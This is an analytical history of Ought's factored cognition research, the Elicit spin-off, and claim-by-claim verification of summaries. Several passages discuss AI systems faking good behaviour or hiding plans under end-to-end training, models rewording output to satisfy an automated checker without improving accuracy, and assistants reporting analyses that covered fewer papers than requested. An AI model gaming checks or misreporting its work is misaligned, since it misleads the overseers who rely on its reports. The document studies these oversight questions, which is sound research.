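Reppert and colleagues had also warned that outcome-based training would overtake process supervision without better infrastructure. Outcome-based training did become dominant, but developers still use programs made of many model calls. They now use outcome-based training to teach models to write such programs, so models keep the steps only if they raise the score. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a weaker Qwen model with rewards on short tasks. Its average score rose from 15.3 to 22.3, while the share of runs in which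 it delegated anything fell from 49.5% to 35.8% as it learned to rely more on plain code. That may be sensible, but the training rewarded correct answers and did nothing to favour steps that a person could follow.

### What is left of the recipes' gains

Ought's recipes mostly helped a model cope with long texts. GPT-5 accepts up to 272,000 tokens of input, about 66 times as many as text-davinci-002, so an ordinary medical paper fits easily. No one appears to have repeated the placebo, adherence or QASPER tests with a recent model that reads the whole paper, so the evidence on whether the recipes would still help is indirect.

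In the benchmarks Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab used, the texts closest in length to a long paper were about 31,000 tokens. On these, Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.2 by reading the text directly and 53.1 as an untrained RLM. The weaker Qwen model scored 52.2 and 25.6 respectively. RLM-27B scored 71.2, but the researchers had trained it for this kind of task and gave the model that read directly no equivalent training. On a reasoning task with texts of about 118,000 tokens, the untrained RLM did better, scoring 85.3 against 69.1 for direct reading.

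Similarly, in the original RLM experiments, GPT-5 did consistently better with decomposition only when the input exceeded about 16,000 tokens, or some 57,000 characters by the Primer's estimate, which is longer than many journal articles. Some of the tasks in those tests also depended on every line of the input, whereas finding out what a placebo contained usually takes a few paragraphs. The part of Ought's gain that came from locating those paragraphs has therefore probably shrunk the most.

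The worked examples that raised the adherence and QASPER scores may have remained more useful, since a larger context window doesn't show the model how much detail an expert wants. A current model might guess the right level of detail without examples, or a compiler like DSPy's might choose better examples than Ought did by selecting them at random. Both possibilities would be easy to test on the original questions.

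Decomposition can still help models trained to reason at length. Hints and subcalls together raised the LongCoT-mini score of GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, by 27 points. Some of that gain may come from Python, especially in chess and logic, where a short program can solve much of the problem. On the much shorter factual questions that Madhwal and colleagues used, splitting usually made the strongest models less accurate. Ought's questions fall somewhere between these two kinds of task. The most direct test would be to run the placebo recipe and a single whole-paper prompt on the same recent model, using the 20 placebos that Ought's program had to describe.

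## Elicit, the 2023 spin-off and the end of Ought's research

Ought stopped its experiments with human participants at the end of 2019. Its research with language models stopped in 2023, when it sold Elicit and most of its staff moved to the new company. The board explained the sale publicly. Ought never published a comparable explanation for ending the earlier experiments, though its founders have since given parts of one.

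### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought had already ended its factored evaluation experiments when the film-review report came out in January 2020. It next built Elicit as a tool for judgmental forecasting, in which people estimate how likely future events are. Forecasters could draw probability distributions, track their beliefs over time, work together and get alerts when a forecast changed. Ought planned to automate more of the forecaster's reasoning later.

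Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought around 2019 and co-founded Elicit with Stuhlmüller, told the story in Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 podcast interview. The team first considered literature reviews but expected too many other people to build tools for them, so it worked on geopolitical forecasts, such as whether China would invade Taiwan. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, the team concluded that forecasters found it harder to do the research behind their beliefs than to express those beliefs as probabilities. In Ought's *AMA*, an August 2022 online question-and-answer session, the team gave the same reason for no longer developing Ergo, its forecasting software library.

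Ought decided at the start of 2021 to build a more general research assistant. The assistant's web page explained almost nothing, but people signed up anyway, and most wrote on the sign-up form that they needed help with literature reviews. Stuhlmüller built the first version in a weekend. It answered questions with lists of claims loosely based on papers, many of them irrelevant. The team printed out bad results and hung them on the wall as an incentive to improve.

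By August 2022, Ought had ten people, and Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users. ICE and the Primer came out that October. When Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, it reported more than 200,000 monthly users.

Ought also tried to build a tree of subquestions into Elicit. Its 2021 feature, composite tasks, used GPT-3 to suggest research questions and split each one into subquestions. Byun told Latent Space that it didn't work and was "kind of overwhelming". A second attempt in late 2022 also fell short because the team had not narrowed the problem enough. By 2024 Elicit was on its fourth attempt, a notebook in which the user adds one step at a time, tests the sequence on a few papers and can then run it on thousands.

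The failure of composite tasks is weak evidence about factored cognition, because the founders gave no measurements and GPT-3 was poor at planning decompositions. But users did have to cope with the whole tree, a burden that accuracy scores don't measure. The notebook was easier to follow because a person built it step by step.

### Ought's case for a product

In the 2022 session, someone asked why Ought was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Stuhlmüller replied that in the human experiments, choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism or implementing it correctly. Ought could have split up reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team found it hard to tell whether decomposition didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. He wrote that the findings "seemed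 brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and that a plan to deploy something would show which tasks mattered.

He had other reasons too. He thought alignment research would eventually have to work in practice, so some groups should develop theory and practice together, especially if advanced AI might arrive soon. Ought's approach depended on reasoning steps that people endorse, so it needed users who cared about good reasoning. The team also liked building things.

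In another reply, Ought said that alignment researchers had identified many dangers to avoid but had few alternatives that were both safer than the usual approach and able to compete with it. Ought wanted Elicit to prove that such an alternative was possible, so that other developers would adopt it because it worked better, even if they didn't care about safety.

Ought wanted Elicit to greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world and to be a scalable system built from supervised steps that people can understand. A popular product could achieve the first goal without the second.

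Stuhlmüller wrote about this tension thirteen months before Elicit became a for-profit company. An impressive research demonstration might be useless to customers, he said, and a feature they loved might teach Ought nothing about alignment. Sometimes the best way to improve the product could be to use a bigger model. He also worried that Ought would split up tasks that didn't need it. He thought combining research with a product had been beneficial so far, but expected Ought to find it harder to make good choices "if we were a for-profit".

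The argument about choosing tasks is convincing, but building a product also biases the choice of tasks. Elicit's users mostly wanted facts from papers, so the placebo and adherence studies dealt mainly with finding those facts rather than with long chains of reasoning. Working on a product made Ought's tasks more realistic but moved the research away from the problems that had made factored cognition interesting for safety.

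Ought published *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* in November 2022 to recruit designers, product managers and software engineers. The article also linked Elicit to iterated amplification through a plan to record every small task that Elicit sent to a model, together with the result. With 1,000 to 100,000 examples, Ought could train a new model to do the work of a compute-intensive recipe in one step. This training is the part of iterated amplification that Ought's published recipes left out, but the recording system did not yet exist.

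### Objections to the product

One participant in the 2022 session worried that an AI that could plan its way through complicated, vague problems was exactly what people feared. Stuhlmüller answered that the danger came from training a whole system on a single feedback signal, because it could learn to fake good behaviour. Ought was instead combining parts that it did not train together. The parts could be smaller models, which would be less able to hide a plan, and each would have a narrow task that people could test thoroughly.

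The Ought team illustrated this with the question of whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither participants nor researchers knew who was getting the treatment. The program would split this into narrower questions, first whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and so on. Eventually a model would only have to judge whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo, which would leave it little room to scheme.

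The participant also worried that the combined system might pursue a goal effectively but in a way nobody wanted. Small, well-tested parts don't rule this out, as Yudkowsky had argued about Christiano's scheme. Stuhlmüller hoped people could show that the combination was correct by reasoning about its structure. This is plausible for a program as small as the placebo recipe, but much harder for an open-ended research assistant.

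Others worried about misuse, because a tool for good reasoning is about as general as a tool can be and someone could use it to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit, and that he considered misuse more tractable than alignment because it resembled problems people already dealt with. One of them then asked whether Ought would reconsider the product if it could not monitor its users. Someone else asked whether speeding up research was a good thing at all. Nobody in the thread answered either question.

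A commenter on *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* made a more basic objection, that product managers and engineers help only if a safety idea needs to operate at scale. Hiring them therefore assumes that the theory is worth scaling up, which Ought had not established for factored cognition. Ought would presumably reply that building Elicit was how it would find out, and the recruitment post listed testing ideas in the real world as a purpose of the work. But a successful product cannot show that factored cognition is worth scaling up unless someone also compares the product with a simpler system.

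Stuhlmüller suggested one way product skills might matter for the research. Other researchers had reported negative results on debate, and he wondered how far these were intrinsic to supervision with little context and how far they came from incidental choices about how people interacted with the models. Ought's film-review experiment had a similar ambiguity, because the rule that rebuttals must be quotations caused some of the errors.

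### The sale

The team that became Elicit bought its product from Ought, the charity it had worked for, so the deal needed some safeguards against terms that favoured the buyers. Ought's board made the decision. Its members were Paul Christiano, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, who had presented the film-review experiments. Ought described them as independent, with no conflicts of interest in the new company. Nonprofit lawyers advised them, and an independent valuer assessed the intellectual property.

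Ought sold that intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to Elicit, and received a stake in the company. The directors published neither the price nor the size of the stake, so outsiders cannot judge how good the deal was for Ought.

Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose as well as to making money. It raised $9 million in its first round of venture funding. The venture capital firm Fifty Years led the round, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising 9m in seed funding*, and the investors included co-founders of GitHub and Dropbox. Ought's *Updates* page lists an earlier announcement of $3.8 million in donations.

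The directors believed the sale was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, because Elicit could now raise money and expand. They also considered it financially prudent for Ought, given the value of its stake. They expected Ought's operations to be "minimal for the next few years" and wrote that Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

Byun told Latent Space that the spin-off was "really not that eventful", since the team had already been releasing features every week as a non-profit. She argued that the mission and the business depended on each other, because Elicit would make no money if it did not help people find the truth.

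That is a reasonable answer to the worry that a company would neglect accuracy, but it doesn't fully answer Stuhlmüller's concern from 2022. Customers will pay for correct answers, but they have no particular reason to fund a study of whether the same model would have been just as accurate without decomposition.

### Why the research ended

In its statement, the board discussed Elicit's future and Ought's finances. It did not say that factored cognition had failed, though two of its three members knew the research well enough to judge it. Any further explanation of the spin-off is an inference.

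The best-supported explanation for the first ending, in 2019, is that the experiments were inconclusive. Stuhlmüller's remarks about brittle findings nearly confirm this, but he made them almost three years later to argue for building a product, not to explain the decision. Inconclusive experiments explain much less about the 2023 ending. By then Ought had spent over two years building Elicit, and its published case studies with language models had given better results than the human trials.

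Labour and cost probably mattered too, since some trees stayed unfinished even at the peak of the human experiments. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that Ought could have run the same experiments with models instead of people if suitable ones had existed in 2017 or 2018. By 2022 he considered models barely good enough to replace crowd workers, which still limited what Ought could learn. But Ought's list of updates includes no later attempt to use models to repeat the game with a judge and two experts, even though better models would have made the experiment cheaper.

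A more speculative explanation for the spin-off is that models trained end to end had become stronger. They reduced the need to split up long texts, and Ought had acknowledged that a bigger model could be the best fix for some product problems. But neither the board nor the founders gave this as a reason for the sale, and Byun said GPT-4 changed Elicit less than GPT-3 had. Elicit also kept using decomposition after the sale, so the spin-off was not simply a retreat from the method.

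Around 2023, Wei Dai commented on the post by Evans, asking what had become of the human experiments and what the outcome implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. His was still the only comment on the post in September 2025.

The founders' interviews come closest to an answer. Byun described the experiments as a simulation of a future in which an AI system could read far more than the person checking it. She said they led to the idea of breaking up complex tasks, which then shaped Elicit. She did not mention how often the judges had been right. Her account and Stuhlmüller's comments from 2022 explain what Ought did next, but not what its results imply for oversight. Ought's staff appear not to have publicly answered that part of Dai's question.

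### Checking summaries claim by claim

One line of the research continued at Elicit. When Ought tried to summarise several papers at once in late 2022, the largest model it could use invented facts and attributed findings to the wrong paper. A year later, *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) presented a way to detect such errors by splitting up the checking.

They counted a claim as a hallucination if the supplied sources did not support it, even if it was true. For example, a summary might say that a transport policy was meant to make a city more sustainable when the source only described how officials carried it out.

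The method has three steps:

1. A language model divides the summary into separate claims.
2. Another call compares each claim with the sources and estimates the probability pᵢ that they support it. With GPT-4, this was the probability of the word "Yes". ChatGPT did not provide probabilities, so its answers counted as 0 or 1.
3. The program multiplies the results, P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, and flags the summary if P falls below a threshold. (The paper has "greater than" here, evidently a slip.)

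Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in different claims are independent, and it makes the method stricter with long summaries. If every claim has a 95% chance of being supported, a summary with five claims scores 0.77 and one with ten scores 0.60. The weakest-link rule in the film-review experiment had a similar effect on large trees.

George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with one faithful summary and one that contains a subtle hallucination. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

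| Model | Examples only | Step-by-step reasoning | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.5% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 75.5% | 76.2% |

The authors suspected that a quirk of the prompt caused GPT-4's 30.9%. For ChatGPT, they also tried listing and checking all the claims in one call, which scored 63.3%. Putting each check in its own call therefore added about eight percentage points, while listing the claims added only two over step-by-step reasoning. For the stronger model, separate checks were only 0.7 points better than step-by-step reasoning, which could be chance. Madhwal and colleagues later found a similar pattern in factual questions.

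The next test used 200 anonymised searches from Elicit. Each model received a question and the abstracts of eight papers, and wrote a summary with citations. To reduce computing costs, the program checked each sentence as a whole, and only against the abstracts it cited.

George and Stuhlmüller's program also collected its criticisms of the unsupported sentences and asked the model to revise its summary accordingly.

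| Model | Reported errors per summary, before and after | Estimated true errors, before and after | Summaries with a reported error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 → 0.69 | 0.84 → 0.46 | 63% → 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 54% → 42% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 → 1.43 | 1.55 → 0.95 | 83% → 72% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 → 1.86 | 1.57 → 1.24 | 87% → 82% |

When the researchers instead had GPT-4 look for false claims in its own summary without separate checks and then revise it, the number of detected errors rose from 1.55 to 2.13. So GPT-4 could use criticism to improve its summary, but it was bad at producing that criticism in a single step. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because the paper's main table gives GPT-4 a starting figure of 1.26, not 1.55.

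The researchers estimated the number of true errors by manually reviewing about a hundred claims. They agreed with 66% of GPT-4's reports of unsupported claims, so they multiplied all the reported numbers by two thirds. They did the same for revised summaries, although the share of false alarms could have changed. The same kind of automated check was used both to correct the summaries and to measure the improvement, so a model may sometimes have reworded a sentence to satisfy the checker without making it more accurate.

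The researchers agreed with GPT-4 every time it judged a claim to be supported. But they also wrote that they would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's criticism, and they had no such criticism for the claims it accepted. Some of their agreement may therefore reflect errors that both they and GPT-4 missed.

The errors were easy to miss. In one abstract, the authors wrote that they had investigated whether certain family doctors got shorter waiting times for their patients, but didn't give the result. The summary said that the doctors did. Other summaries slightly exaggerated a finding, or cited two papers for a claim that only one supported. Elicit had given such checks to contractors without specialist knowledge, who agreed on which claims were unsupported only 38% of the time.

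This is the most direct continuation of Ought's factored evaluation. It gave the judge a whole abstract instead of a few short quotations, which supplied much of the context whose absence had misled the film-review judges. The judge's task was also easier, because it only required comparing a sentence with its source.

The checker is useful for oversight because it worked without a gold standard. George and Stuhlmüller hoped that similar methods could help people supervise models on richer tasks. They also suggested training a model on its corrected summaries and repeating the process, which would resemble iterated amplification. But checking each sentence against its source cannot show that a summary left out the most important study or that the source itself is wrong.

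### Elicit's methods after the sale

Earlier versions of Elicit had to find the relevant part of a paper before answering, so it was always clear which passage an answer came from. Models soon had context windows long enough to take in a whole paper, and Elicit had to find the supporting passage after answering. In 2024, Byun described this as a shift from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation. Ought had moved in the same direction with its human participants in 2019.

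Finding a matching quotation after the model has answered does not prove that the model used it. Stuhlmüller suggested removing the passage and asking the question again to see whether the answer changed, but he considered this expensive. Elicit also kept its older pipeline for searches across many papers. Engineers could tell which step of that pipeline had broken, but they had little information to explain why a new model suddenly failed to find something in a long text.

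In early 2025, Elicit began rebuilding its product around AI agents, which choose their own steps. Its founders described the result in a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. Elicit's engineers designed a small programming language with operations such as screening papers and extracting data. An agent writes a program in this language, and Elicit then runs it exactly as written, so if the program applies a step to 10,000 papers, every paper goes through it.

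Stuhlmüller gave an informal example of why this matters. He asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked afterwards how many papers they had analysed, he was told it was not 100. He gave no detailed results and sells a competing product, so this is only an illustration. The problem is that a report based on 40 papers can look just like one based on 100.

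Running the steps as written guarantees that they happen, but their results can still be wrong. Running them this way is most useful for questions such as whether any published paper contradicts a claim. Nobody can check the answer "no" just by looking at it, so a supervisor has to know where the program searched and how it decided what to exclude. A record of the process lets the supervisor judge those choices without already knowing the answer, which is the kind of help Ought had wanted.

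The division of labour is quite different from that in Ought's recipes, though, because engineers now supply the operations and the model arranges them. Stuhlmüller expected Elicit to rely increasingly on one highly capable model that hands simpler jobs to smaller ones. In 2022 he had argued that small parts with narrow tasks would be safer than one large model. A capable model trained end to end now does the planning, where a hidden aim or a serious mistake would do the most damage.

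Elicit still presents process supervision as its way of avoiding new risks, but Stuhlmüller was less certain in the 2026 interview. When asked how to deal with models that don't do what they were told, he said it was "still open" whether to check their outputs or their process. He was interested in a middle way, in which a model would provide a "certificate" with its answer. This could show which sources it used and how the conclusion would change if an input were different. A formal proof serves this purpose in mathematics, but he thought people had hardly developed equivalents for less exact subjects.

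Byun drew a similar lesson from ICE. She said that checking a model's work by going through its steps in order is slow and becomes impractical as the record grows. She favoured independent tests, such as checking whether the conclusions contradict one another and how much they change when the inputs change. This is a significant change of emphasis, because Ought had built ICE to make every step visible.

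Elicit was also working on explicit models of a subject, such as a diagram of how a cancer treatment acts on a cell or a table of expected sales. These models were meant to keep the system's answers about predictions and interventions consistent with one another, and to let people inspect what the system had learned. Stuhlmüller called this ongoing research.

By then, academics and other individuals were Elicit's largest group of users, and the interviewer said its customers included seven of the 20 largest life-science companies. Those companies used Elicit, for example, to rank possible drug targets or assemble evidence for regulators.

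Ought has shown no sign of resuming research. In January 2026, the spin-off notice was still the newest item on its list of updates. In September 2026, its homepage still described a "product-driven research lab" and invited donations, but the latest work it listed was from 2022. Elicit has customers, but there is no public evidence that it has returned profits to its investors, the board's condition for possibly reviving Ought.
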